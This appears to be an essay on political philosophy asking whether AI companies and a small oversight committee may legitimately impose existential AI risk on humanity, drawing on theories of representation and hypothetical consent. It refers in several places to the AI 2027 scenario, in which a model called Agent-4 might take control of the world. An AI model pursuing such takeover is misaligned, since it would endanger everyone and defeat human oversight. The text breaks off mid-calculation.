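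Many organisations now speak for people who never elected them. Oxfam campaigns for the world's poor and Greenpeace for the environment. In *The Representative Claim*, the political theorist Michael Saward (2006) treats all representation, elected or not, as a matter of claims. Someone claims that a certain person or group stands for certain others, and an audience may accept, reject or ignore the claim. Every claim describes both what the would-be representative can do and the people represented. Saward's example of a failed claim comes from Michael Howard, the Conservative leader in the 2005 British election. Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, but the election result did not support that portrayal.

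Saward objects that people who talk of trustees and delegates assume the interests of the represented are already there to be known, when representatives choose how to portray them. Humanity can be portrayed in many ways. When Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, he depicts people who are waiting for cures. Someone who campaigns for a ban depicts people who never asked for AI. Both groups exist, and many people belong to both.

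Saward thinks the represented can always answer back: "who are you to tell me what I want?" He also warns that a claim to represent people can silence them, because their absence is harder to notice when someone already seems to be speaking for them. Saward (2016) argues in *Fragments of equality in representative politics* that a claim is democratically legitimate only if the appropriate constituency actually accepts it under suitable conditions. Saward's *What's going on in representation* suggests asking what the people subject to a claim make of it and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims.

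By that test, an AI company's claim to act for humanity is unproven at best, because nobody has asked humanity whether it accepts the claim. The people who have responded are mostly recruits, investors, customers and officials, and their acceptance cannot stand in for everyone else's. Wilker takes up this difficulty in Saward's theory in *Who is the Relevant Audience*.

The companies can draw some support from Saward, who thinks unelected representatives can sometimes do things elected ones cannot, such as taking up neglected grievances, reacting to sudden events and speaking for people across borders. He also notes that they have to make their case openly because they can't point to an election. The head of an AI company could say that she is freer than any president to consider people in Lagos and Lima.

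But Oxfam mostly asks others to act. If the world's poor disowned it, governments would have less reason to listen, and it would lose most of its influence. OpenAI could still start a training run the same day if most people on earth disowned it, because an AI company's power depends mostly on chips, money and staff. Saward's theory works best for people whose power depends on others believing their claims, so it fits Oxfam better than it fits an AI company.

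### Montanaro and Rubenstein on unelected power

In *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, Montanaro argues that a representative can be democratic without being elected, because people can also authorise and discipline a representative in other ways, for example by joining, donating, speaking up or leaving. The usual view requires authorisation through an election and formal accountability in office, which makes the work of Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono undemocratic however much good it achieves. Montanaro's main test is whether the people who can authorise and discipline a representative are the same people the representative's actions affect. By this test, a charity for refugees that answers only to its donors represents the refugees badly.

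An AI company does badly on this test because the investors, employees and customers who can put pressure on it are a tiny and unusual part of the people whom a catastrophe would affect. A farmer in Peru who has never used a chatbot would be affected too, but he can't put pressure on the company as a customer.

Montanaro also argues, in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, that speaking for people who have not organised themselves gives them a chance to become a public, by accepting or rejecting what others say on their behalf. This could matter a good deal for humanity, which has no parliament and hardly any habit of deciding things together. When AI executives warned in September 2026 that their own technology was moving too fast, they did the public a service by giving people everywhere something to agree or disagree with. But this would amount to self-determination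 only if the public's answer could change what the companies did.

Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist who studies aid organisations, starts from the fact that weak people often cannot punish powerful ones. In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007) she divides accountability into setting standards, finding out whether the powerful have met them, and imposing sanctions if they have not. When the people affected cannot do these things themselves, a third party can sometimes do one or more of them instead. Rubenstein calls this surrogate accountability and considers it second best. Fox's bill attempted surrogate accountability, with Parliament acting for the people of India.

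During its pause in August, OpenAI set the standard and judged whether it had met it. A surrogate could take over any part of this process. An independent laboratory might test the models, and a regulator might set the threshold or forbid the restart. Independent testing alone would be an improvement, but the company would not be very accountable if it could carry on after a bad result.

Surrogates have their own purposes, as the fate of Fox's bill shows. A regulator in Washington might stop a dangerous training run to protect the public, to please a rival company, or to save the computing power for the army. Its reasons would suit people in Lima only by chance, and those people could not dismiss the regulator if its reasons did not suit them.

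In a later article, *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, Rubenstein argues that critics should ask whether large aid organisations misuse their power over vulnerable people, and that it is beside the point that nobody elected Oxfam. This argument seems to apply even more to AI companies. An executive could stop claiming to represent humanity and say that she just runs a business, but she could still expose everyone to the same danger, and giving up a doubtful claim to legitimacy would not give her a better one.

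### Officials and the people outside their borders

Elected governments may have a better claim than companies to make these decisions. Unlike a company head, a US president has a mandate from citizens who can remove her, and courts, a legislature and an opposition can obstruct her in the meantime. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so most of the world has no vote in choosing or removing her.

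Suppose the residents of the building with the old boiler hold a proper meeting, hear the engineer and vote for a new boiler whose exhaust blows into the windows of the house next door. The neighbours can object that nobody asked them, even though the vote was fair and the residents were entitled to spend their own money. Their objection relies on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

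In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that a group cannot settle by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. The all-affected principle, which gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. Goodin concludes that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

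Many people take this as proof that the principle is flawed. A new bakery may ruin the old one across the street, but hardly anyone thinks the old baker should get a vote on whether it opens. One alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those whom a law or government binds. The Bayreuth thesis *Voice and Vote* treats the two as aspects of a single principle, but they give different answers here. American law does not bind a farmer in Peru, so on the narrower principle he has no claim to a say in what American companies build.

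Goodin's conclusion is much less strange when the decision could kill everyone. The bakery example is a problem because it takes so little to count as affected. Even if we counted only people whom a decision exposes to a serious risk of death, the farmer would still be included. The all-subjected principle leaves him out, but it was designed for taxes and criminal law, and it is odd to say that a government needs a person's authority to fine him but not to risk his life.

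Goodin does not expect a world electorate soon, so he considers second-best remedies, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or having it compensate them afterwards. Compensation often makes sense for pollution, but it would be useless after human extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Limits are more promising, and states can agree on them by treaty. An elected official can negotiate such a treaty and bind her country to it, which a company's chief executive cannot do.

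Officials are also supposed to put their own citizens first, which weakens their claim to act for people in other countries. In *AI 2027*, one of the main reasons for keeping Agent-4 running is to preserve America's lead, and a person in Lagos may not care whether the lead is American or Chinese. The head of a company can at least claim to serve everyone, and has some commercial reason to do so if the company has millions of customers in Nigeria.

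Still, an elected official's national mandate gives her much stronger grounds for stopping a dangerous training run than for helping it continue. A government that forbids the run is using its authority over a company under its own laws. Foreigners may lose some benefit, and the loss could be grave if AI would soon have produced a cure, but withholding a benefit from people is usually easier to justify than putting their lives at risk. A government that orders the run to continue, or joins a committee that lets it continue, endangers billions of people who gave it no mandate.

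### Himmelreich against "democratizing AI"

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, raises five objections to the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the demand meets no real need for legitimation and duplicates existing institutions. In his view, participation also uses up resources, which leads to injustices of its own, and it is morally short-sighted because the public overlooks things too. Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

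Much of this is persuasive. Companies make thousands of decisions about AI products, and most of them, like the design of a dishwasher, do not need a public vote. People with two jobs and small children do not have free evenings for consultations on chatbots, so those who attend will tend to have time and strong opinions. Fuerstein's zoning committee had a similar experience. It may be much better to improve existing legislatures, courts and regulators than to build a parallel system for one technology.

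The objection about legitimation is weaker for the decisions at issue here. It is plausible for the tone of a chatbot or the layout of an app, but not for a decision that might end with an AI system in control of the world, which needs legitimation if any decision does. Himmelreich himself proposes making the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic. That would put the companies under more supervision by public officials, so his argument does not support leaving the decisions to the companies. His proposal also does not solve the problem of foreigners, because a more democratic American agency would still act for Americans.

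### What the few share with everyone else

Burke's definition lets us ask of each decision whether leaders and the public have the same interests. Their interests largely match on survival, because an AI system that killed everyone would also kill the members of the Oversight Committee and their children. This shared risk is a safeguard. The East India Company's directors offered no such safeguard, since they could live comfortably in London through a famine in Bengal. The shared risk is also a good reason to believe executives who say they do not want a catastrophe.

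It is a much weaker reason to think that they will accept only the risks that other people would accept. By the previous section's simple calculation, the highest acceptable probability of a takeover is B/(B + L). Suppose an executive and a shopkeeper in Lagos agree that the loss, L, is 99. The shopkeeper expects modest gains from AI, so his benefit, B, is 1, and his limit is 1/100, or 1%. The executive expects the same general gains, plus a fortune and a place in history, so her B is 11, and her limit is 11/110, or 10%. If the true risk is 5%, she should continue by her own calculation, and he should want her to stop. They disagree because she has more to gain, even though she fears the disaster as much as he does and is not deceiving herself.

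The numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. A rich executive already has a very good life to lose, while someone with a fatal illness might accept a large risk for the chance of a cure. Older people may be less willing than young ones to wait. People are therefore more alike in fearing death than in what they would risk their lives for.

Wealth and power are not shared in this way. If OpenBrain succeeds, its owners become enormously rich, and other people get whatever the owners or their governments choose to pass on. Power is worse, because more for one person can mean less for another. A company head may sincerely want to spread the gains and give up control later. But her interests conflict with the public's on whether she should hold that control in the first place, so she cannot be the public's virtual representative on that question. Protestant members of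 Parliament shared Irish Catholics' interest in good harvests, but this did not make them good judges of whether Catholics should vote.

People also disagree about values, including how much weight to give to religion, family, personal freedom and the lives of animals. Someone has to decide how a very capable AI system will treat these disagreements, and if the system becomes powerful enough, the decision could last a long time. An atheist executive in San Francisco and a Pentecostal pastor in Lagos may be equally decent and keen to survive, but each might be horrified to live in a world arranged by the other. A single decision can also affect both survival and control. When the Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4, it decides how much danger everyone will face. It also decides that, if all goes well, OpenBrain and the White House will control whatever Agent-4 builds.

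## What hypothetical consent can and cannot justify

The members of the Oversight Committee could admit that nobody outside the company and the administration chose them, and that they do not share everyone's interests, but still argue that people everywhere would agree to the decision if they knew what the committee knows. Whether that is true is a hard question. Even if it is, the argument depends on premise 5 of the trustee claim, that such hypothetical agreement confers legitimacy. Philosophers have debated that principle since at least the 1970s.

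### The patient and the bridge

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch starts with cases where it seems natural to appeal to what a person would have agreed to. An unconscious patient in an emergency room will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors usually need a patient's consent to give one, and she can't consent. But she would have agreed if she had been awake, and this seems to be part of why the doctor may go ahead.

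In another case, loosely based on one of John Stuart Mill's, a man is about to walk onto an unstable bridge. You share no language and the interpreter will take time to arrive, so you hold him back. He is awake and wants to cross, but if he had known the bridge was unstable, he would have agreed to be held back or changed his plans.

The third case is the state. Most people have never agreed to live under their government, but perhaps they would have if they had been rational, and perhaps that is enough to make its authority legitimate. The trustee claim is also about power over people, but it depends on what they would agree to if they were informed, as in the bridge case.

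Enoch then changes the first case so that the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against transfusions. She needs the blood as badly as the first patient, survival would be just as good for her, and she is equally silent. Enoch isn't sure it would be wrong to give her the transfusion, but he is sure there is some moral difference between the two cases. The obvious way to describe that difference is that the first patient would have consented to the transfusion and the second would have refused it.

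### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments from hypothetical consent in a criticism of John Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, quotes Dworkin's reply that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of a real one. There may be good reasons why I would have agreed to a rule if asked, and those reasons may make it fair to enforce the rule against me. But the fact that I would have agreed is not a further reason to enforce it, as my actual agreement would have been.

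Enoch explains the objection by treating consent as a power. If you own a bicycle, you can make it permissible for me to ride it by consenting. Like other powers, consent has an effect only when you use it. The fact that you would have consented does not make my ride permissible, just as a runner does not get the medal because she would have won under other conditions.

Stark gives a more everyday example. If I promise a man $25 to weed my garden and then refuse to pay, he has a right to the money. If he weeds it without asking and tells me that I would have agreed to pay $25, he has no such right, even if he is correct about me. Much the same is true of the heating engineer who replaced the boiler. Even if all her neighbours would have agreed to the new boiler, that does not mean each household owes her a twentieth of the bill. They may owe her something because they are all warmer, but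 that debt would come from the benefit she gave them, not from what they would have agreed to.

On Dworkin's view, the Oversight Committee does not have permission from the people it endangers, even if it can predict perfectly how they would answer if asked.

### The Transitivity Argument

A second objection is harder to answer. The unconscious patient would presumably have agreed to treatment because she wants to live, is afraid of death, and cares about people and projects she can return to only if she survives. But those already seem to be good enough reasons for the doctor to treat her. Her hypothetical consent seems to follow from these reasons without adding any justification of its own.

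Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. The "normative upshot" is the moral result, such as the doctor being allowed to give the transfusion, and the "underlying reasons" are whatever makes it true that the person would consent.

1. The normative upshot holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of the underlying reasons.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
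4. Therefore the normative upshot holds in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the normative upshot.

To deny step 2, someone would have to say that the imagined consent is based on nothing, which is odd. People ask what a conscious, informed or rational person would agree to because such a person would respond to the right considerations. Step 3 is also hard to reject, although Enoch sees a possible gap in the argument. If a patient would have agreed for bad reasons, those reasons would cause her consent without counting in favour of the treatment, and "in virtue of" would then mean one thing in step 1 and another in step 2.

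Suppose a member of the Oversight Committee says that informed people would want to keep Agent-4 running. When someone asks why, she answers that the model may cure terrible diseases and that a Chinese model would be more dangerous. According to the Transitivity Argument, she should simply have argued from these reasons, which may be good ones, because humanity's imagined agreement adds nothing to them.

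The argument still allows hypothetical consent to serve as evidence. A Christian who asks what Jesus would do may treat the answer as a very reliable sign of what is right, without thinking that Jesus's doing something makes it right. Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch that something similar could be true of small matters, such as gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake her at the last stop. The thought that she would not mind may just be a sign that there is nothing wrong with touching her.

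Anyone who defends premise 5 has to answer both objections, and Jeremy Waldron's work helps explain why it is hard to answer them together. He distinguished theories in which consent matters because it engages a person's will from theories in which it matters because it shows that the person has the right kind of reasons. Stark quotes him as saying that asking what people would accept, instead of what they do accept, shifts the focus from the will to reasons. Enoch turns this distinction into a dilemma. If consent matters because of the will, Dworkin's objection applies, since a person who would have agreed has not exercised her will. If it matters because of reasons, the Transitivity Argument applies, since the reasons are there anyway.

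### Different reasons for the same answer

Enoch is willing to grant the first four steps of the Transitivity Argument, but he denies that the fifth follows from them. He draws a comparison with solubility. Whether a material dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, and several different structures might make it soluble. If a biological process needs something soluble, and any of those structures would do, the best explanation of the process appeals to solubility and leaves out the particular structure. Solubility therefore helps explain the process even though it depends on physical structure.

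The reasons behind hypothetical consent may not affect whether it justifies an action. The unconscious patient might have agreed to treatment because she feared death, loved life, felt a duty to her family, obeyed doctors blindly, or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases, but not when she would have refused, then what matters is that she would have agreed, and he doesn't need to know why. Actual consent is similar, since a surgeon rarely has to find out why a patient signed the form. Enoch adds that the patient's reasons and the doctor's may differ. A doctor who doesn't believe a Christian Scientist's doctrine may still hesitate to treat her because she would have refused.

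This reply works well when the imagined change is "had she been conscious", because the answer then depends on what she herself wants. It also works for the bridge, where the change is supplying one missing fact. It works less well for "had he been rational". Finding out what a rational citizen would agree to may require first deciding what there is good reason to agree to, and those reasons, rather than the hypothetical consent, would then provide the justification. Enoch makes an exception for a thin idea of rationality, on which being rational is only a matter of choosing effective ways to achieve one's own ends.

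"Had they been informed" looks like the bridge case, which is good news for the trustee claim. But it can easily turn into the other kind. Suppose someone tells the committee that a grandmother in Lima has read everything about Agent-4, including the case for continuing, and still says no. A member might answer that she can't have understood it, or that she is not being reasonable about risk. By then the member is relying on his own view of what is reasonable, and her agreement has dropped out of the argument. (What should count as being informed is a large problem in itself.)

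### Religious commitment and fear of needles

Even when it is clear what a person would say, some refusals seem to matter more than others. Enoch compares the unconscious Christian Scientist with an unconscious man who would also refuse the transfusion, but only because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks it is fine to treat the man with the fear of needles, but finds treating the Christian Scientist much more troubling.

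Enoch explains this difference by the place each refusal has in the patient's life. The man probably sees his fear as something that happens to him, and he may want to get rid of it. The Christian Scientist sees her commitment as part of who she is, and she wants to keep it and have it guide what she does. Enoch draws here on Harry Frankfurt's work on the desires people have about their own desires. Going against a commitment that a person endorses in this way is, Enoch says, a kind of assault on the self. Rationality does not explain the difference between the two cases, because we can stipulate that neither patient would have refused if fully rational. Nor does the difference depend on how they would feel afterwards, since the Christian Scientist's religion might forbid her to accept blood without giving her cause for distress once she has received it.

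A person's deep commitments may not make his hypothetical consent superfluous. Enoch considers a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is as committed as anyone, but who would have given in and asked for a blood transfusion if he had been awake. His commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch finds the case unclear, and thinks it differs from both that of the firm believer and that of the ordinary patient. If he is right, commitments and hypothetical consent both matter.

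Some objections to advanced AI are probably like the fear of needles. A man who dreads intelligent machines because of a film he saw as a child might be glad to lose that fear. Others believe that human beings should govern themselves, or that a parent must never risk a child's life, and would not want to lose those convictions. On Enoch's account, someone who acts for all these people may give the first sort of objection much less weight than the second. But the committee cannot tell which sort a stranger has, and it is not obvious that it should try. Enoch says that he is not yet doing politics, and that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments.

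### Sovereignty and the salt

Enoch judges whether an imagined substitute is good enough by asking why people want the real thing. People want water because they are thirsty, and imaginary water doesn't relieve thirst. Assessing premise 5 therefore requires asking why actual consent matters. Enoch thinks that it matters partly because of autonomy, and that autonomy includes two interests.

He introduces them with the example of a family dinner. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes won't pass him the salt. He appreciates her concern, but it is his body and his life, so sometimes he insists. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy by taking over a decision that was his. He has no deep commitment to salt, though, so an unsalted dinner does not stop him from living by his own values.

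Enoch calls the interest at stake here sovereignty, which is the interest in having the last say on matters that are one's own to decide. Nonalienation is the interest in being treated in line with one's deep commitments, and it is what makes the Christian Scientist's case so troubling. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because a doctor who does what the patient would have wanted respects her commitments. It can't serve sovereignty, because once I have made a decision that is mine to make, it doesn't matter what I would have decided under other conditions.

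Sex is the clearest example, because it is so important that each person has the final say over it. Enoch holds that when a person has said no, no claim that she would have agreed under other conditions could make sex permissible. A less grave example is a composer whose score contains an apparent mistake. Someone who quietly corrects it might be respecting her sovereignty. If he changes it while she insists that the note is right, he may still think he is being true to her music, but he can't claim to be respecting her final say.

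Enoch thinks that in politics people care about both interests and are especially right to care about sovereignty. If a dictator governed in line with everyone's deep commitments, that would count in favour of the arrangement, but people would still have no say. He concludes that hypothetical-consent accounts of legitimate political authority are "hopeless".

If this is right, premise 5 is false. In *AI 2027*, European leaders are demanding a pause while the committee deliberates. They are conscious and have said what they want, so the committee is in the daughter's position towards them, though the stakes are far higher. A farmer in Peru hasn't said anything, but only because nobody has asked him. A defender could still compare him with the unconscious patient, whose case Enoch thinks no longer raises the question of sovereignty in the same way. Whether a shortage of time could make the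 farmer relevantly like the patient depends on what emergencies permit.

An example that Enoch credits to Japa Pallikkathayil makes things harder for the committee. An absent colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. Many people might likewise accept a good deal of risk from AI if someone consulted them properly, but be furious to learn that ten strangers had accepted it on their behalf. Enoch suggests that in such cases we may need to ask what an ideal adviser would want done to the person as he actually is, which for the colleague means as someone whom nobody has asked.

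When a danger affects everybody, political sovereignty has to be a share in the decision instead of a veto over it. I can have the last say about my salt, but if eight billion people each had a veto over what to do with Agent-4, nobody could decide anything, including whether to shut the model down. This does little to support the committee's claim to decide, because people outside it don't have even the share that a voter who loses an election has had.

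### What Stark thinks hypothetical consent is for

Stark defends hypothetical consent without claiming that it binds anyone. She agrees with Dworkin that it can't justify forcing people to obey, and writes that "only actual consent sanctions coercion". But she thinks that he and many other critics have mistaken its purpose, which is to show that a political principle is justified. Showing that a particular person has an obligation to follow the principle, so that the state may make her, is a separate task.

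A citizen of the United States can think that Canada's government is perfectly legitimate without having any duty to do military service there. On Stark's account, legitimacy is necessary but not sufficient for political obligation, and theorists have to explain obligation in some other way. Rawls, for example, relies on a natural duty to support just institutions.

Stark's account of how hypothetical consent could justify political principles begins with equality. If everyone has the same moral standing, nobody should have authority over people who have no reason to recognise it, so political principles need a justification that works for everybody. But people disagree deeply about morality, and a justification that relied on one group's moral outlook would not work for the rest. Hypothetical consent theorists therefore ask what people would choose if they were rational, understood human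 needs and had believable human motives, and in some theories if they also lacked information that might bias them. Real people then have a reason to accept the result.

This also gives her an answer to the second objection. She argues that in some versions of the theory, a principle is just only because idealised people would choose it. Similarly, the winner of a fair lottery is entitled to the prize only because the draw was fair, since there was no correct winner beforehand. If justice works like that, no independent argument for the principle could make the agreement unnecessary. Critics will want to know why this procedure is the right one. Stark argues only that the appeal to agreement is not empty, and doesn't try to show that the procedure gives the best foundation for political principles.

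Stark's vocabulary matters for the trustee claim because by a legitimate principle or institution she means a justified one. When she writes in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy* that hypothetical consent can "legitimate political arrangements", she means that it can justify them, not that it gives anyone the standing to decide. In the story of the boiler, hypothetical consent would help to show that the engineer had chosen well. Stark notes that another philosopher, A. John Simmons, rejects her equation of legitimacy with justification. She also warns against saying that hypothetical consent makes obedience nearly voluntary. A patient may have every reason to undergo an operation, but if surgeons perform it against her will, she has not undergone it voluntarily.

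Her theory is also about general principles, such as one that allows private property, while a vote about one AI model is a single decision. The committee would first need a principle that covers the vote. That principle might be that a small group may expose everyone to a risk of death whenever it judges the gains worth it. People seem unlikely to choose that principle if they did not know whether they would be sitting on the committee or selling vegetables in Lima. They would probably want some outside check, perhaps with an exception for real emergencies.

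Even if the parties to an imagined agreement chose the committee's principle, Stark's argument would not entitle these ten people to impose the risk on others. Stark's remark about coercion doesn't strictly apply, since the committee isn't ordering the vegetable seller to do anything. But if imagined agreement can't entitle a gardener to $25, it would be surprising if such agreement could entitle somebody to endanger a person's life.

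### Estlund's normative consent

David Estlund tries to justify more with hypothetical consent than Stark does. He wants it to ground authority, by which he means the power to give people duties by telling them what to do.

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, points out an odd asymmetry in ordinary thinking about consent. Nearly everyone agrees that consent is void under some conditions. A signature given at gunpoint has no force, and if I lend you my car without knowing that you have no licence, my permission is arguably void too. But theories that require actual consent put no such conditions on refusal, so a person escapes the authority however bad her reasons for refusing are. Estlund proposes that refusal can also be void, in some cases because it is morally wrong. The person is then under the authority just as if she had agreed. He calls this normative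 consent.

Estlund's main example is an air crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. It would be wrong of Joe not to agree. If he refuses, a theory that requires actual consent implies that she has no authority over him, because, as Estlund puts it, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds this implausible. He also argues that the attendant has real authority, and that Joe's duty goes beyond following her when she is right. Suppose she tells him to fetch bandages and he correctly thinks it would be wiser to look for water first. He should still fetch the bandages, unless a great deal depends on it.

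One objection is that Joe at least had the chance to refuse, while most people never get one. Estlund answers it in a later chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*. He considers a case in which the attendant has no time to ask for Joe's agreement, but Joe would have been wrong to withhold it. Joe's refusal would have been void, so asking him would have given him a choice that made no difference to his duties. Estlund sees no moral basis for thinking that Joe escapes the attendant's authority because nobody offered him that choice.

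Estlund also answers the objection that the underlying reasons explain authority and hypothetical consent adds nothing. Judith Thomson had written that what matters is whatever makes a thing worthy of a person's consent, not the fact that she would consent to it. Estlund replies that if being worthy of consent is part of the explanation, then consent is too, and that if Thomson meant to leave consent out altogether, she needs another argument. Joe's duty to agree rests on further facts, such as the injured passengers and the attendant's training, but something that rests on other facts can still explain things. The Transitivity Argument starts from the claim that authority holds in virtue of hypothetical consent, so it can hardly refute that claim by showing that authority also holds in virtue of something deeper.

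Estlund adds that calling a refusal void is informative because refusals usually work. He compares this to explaining a man's baldness by saying that he was powerless to prevent it. That would normally be a bizarre explanation, but it would be a rather good one if he could prevent baldness in everybody else.

### The criticisms of normative consent

Gopal Sreenivasan made the second objection to Estlund in a 2009 article, "'Oh, But You Should Have'". Enoch cites it as one of several versions of the thought behind the Transitivity Argument. In Joe's case, the thought is that the injured passengers and the attendant's training already give him a duty to do as she says. It seems roundabout to say that they give him a duty to agree, and that he has a duty to obey because he ought to have agreed.

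Enoch thinks normative consent is especially open to this objection. His own reply was that a patient may have any number of reasons for agreeing, and the doctor needs to know only that she would agree. Estlund can't easily say this about Joe, because he imagines Joe acting as morality requires, and to find out what Joe would then do, we must first work out what he has moral reason to do. Estlund answers that a duty to consent can rest on reasons and still explain something. This shows that the duty might help explain why Joe must obey, but in the wrecked plane it is hard to tell whether it does, because the reasons for agreeing and for obeying are nearly the same.

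Edmundson (2011) raised a different objection, that consent theories have too few of the virtues of actual consent to support a duty to obey the state. Estlund concedes part of this. He distinguishes asking what a coma patient would have chosen, given her own beliefs and desires, from asking what anyone would choose who met some standard of reason or morality. The first question may have a real connection with the patient's will. Normative consent can take account of a person's own aims, but its distinctive claim, which he calls "anti-voluntarist", is that a wrongful refusal has no force. A decision-maker who relies on it is claiming that people ought to agree and that their refusal would not matter, rather than that they would agree if they were informed.

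Estlund's theory can justify the Oversight Committee's authority only if it would be wrong for people to refuse consent. Joe's refusal is wrong because the passengers are badly hurt, the attendant is trained to help them, and she only wants him to carry bandages. The committee wants people to accept some chance of losing control of the world to a machine. Its own experts disagree about the danger, and four of its ten members vote to stop. A mother in Lima who refuses to let the committee gamble with her children's lives may be mistaken about the odds, but she is hardly despicable. If her refusal is not wrong, it still counts in full under Estlund's theory.

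A vote to stop would be easier to defend by appeal to hypothetical consent, because a person who insisted on running Agent-4 at once, whatever the risk to everyone else, might well be acting wrongly.

Estlund also limits his theory by allowing that a refusal may be binding even when it is wrong. Suppose your dog has settled in a neighbour's yard and the neighbour, purely to annoy you, won't let you in to fetch it. He is wrong to refuse, but if nobody is in danger and the dog will soon come out, you may still have to stay off his land. Refusing sexual contact is a clearer case, since the refusal is binding even if the person had bad reasons for it.

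Estlund suggests that people may have a weightier interest in not being imposed upon than in not having duties to obey, so a wrongful refusal could be void when it refuses authority but still effective when it refuses interference. He can't yet say where the line falls or why, and calls this an important unanswered question. Wherever that line falls, the committee's action seems to be interference, because it imposes a danger on the farmer in Peru without giving him orders or needing his obedience. On Estlund's view, then, the farmer's refusal may keep its force even if it is wrongful.

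Estlund's theory of authority might in any case not be what the committee needs. Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that Estlund separates a state's authority, its power to create duties, from its legitimacy. A state is legitimate in this sense if it may issue and enforce its commands "owing to the process by which they were produced". The committee wants permission to act more than a power to create duties. If that permission had to come from the process, the committee would have to defend a closed vote among people from one company and one administration.

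### What the committee could still claim

Hypothetical consent still has some worth. Enoch points out that consent can matter by degrees. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong may still think a punch between willing boxers is less wrong than a punch in the street. Similarly, the committee's decision may have wronged people less if nearly all of them would have accepted it than if they would have hated it. That would count in favour of the act, but it would not give the ten members a right to decide.

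Even this consideration is weaker for a decision about everyone than for a decision about one patient. A doctor with two unconscious patients can give blood to one and withhold it from the other, who is a Christian Scientist, but the committee can't run Agent-4 for some people and not for others. If nine people in ten would agree to keep it running, roughly 800 million would not. Some of them would be like the man who fears needles, but the rest would have deep reasons for refusing, and the decision would go against their commitments even though seven billion others agreed.

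The committee can also use hypothetical consent as evidence, although it is better at exposing bad decisions than at confirming good ones. If a member honestly tries to find a reason for accepting the risk that would matter to a shopkeeper in Lagos, and can't, that is a warning that the decision may be bad. Finding a reason quickly is much weaker evidence that the decision is good, because the member answered the question herself on the shopkeeper's behalf.

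The bridge case was first used to support hypothetical consent, but it fits a vote to stop much better than a vote to continue. If the committee shut Agent-4 down for a while, it would be holding people back from a bridge that may not bear their weight, whereas keeping it running would be marching them across. In the bridge case, the interpreter eventually arrives. If the man then understands the danger and still wants to cross, he has given an actual answer, and nobody can justify continuing to hold him by saying that he would have agreed to it.

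## What "informed humanity" would agree to

The man on the bridge can answer once the interpreter arrives, but nobody can put a question about Agent-4 to eight billion people in an afternoon, so a defender of the trustee claim has to work out what they would say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* divides such theories into elements that include who the parties are, how they agree and what they agree to. The phrase "what informed humanity would agree to" leaves all of these open. People might be agreeing to one decision, or to letting these leaders decide for them. "Informed" could mean that they have learned one missing fact, or that they have become much wiser. The phrase also doesn't specify whether everyone has to agree or only a majority. Depending on how these details are filled in, informed humanity would accept a very high risk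 of extinction, refuse almost any risk, or have no single answer.

### What people would be agreeing to

The difference between accepting one decision and accepting the people who make it matters more with AI than with the boiler, because AI involves a long series of decisions. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. They say no. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's then-upcoming decision to release GPT-5. One difference he notes is that the taxi driver asked the people he would be putting at risk.

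Häggström also discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. The total risk could be much lower if nearly all the danger comes from a few very capable models. But a person who would accept one such release has not necessarily agreed to an indefinite series of them.

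A defender who says that people would agree to one particular decision has to make the case again for the next one. If people would agree to let these leaders decide, that would cover the whole series of decisions, but it is much more to agree to. A person who trusts the leaders about one model may not want to trust them about the next thirty.

The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a related complaint in *Obsolete*. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, gathered about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document meant to guide the model's behaviour. Lovely calls this kind of exercise little more than "market research", because the company decides what to do with the answers and asks only how people would adjust the technology, not whether it should exist. That is a little harsh, since it's worth knowing how people want a chatbot to behave. But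 he is right that their answers don't amount to agreement that anyone should build a machine more capable than they are.

What people would agree to also depends on the alternatives. They might accept a large risk if the only other choice were to give up advanced AI forever, but refuse the same risk if waiting a year would reduce it.

### A gamble that divides informed people

Imagine a gamble that kills everyone with probability p and otherwise adds g years to each person's life. Someone with r years left can expect r years if nobody takes the gamble, and (1 − p)(r + g) years if somebody does. The benefit, B in the earlier calculation, is g years and the loss, L, is r years, so she gains only if

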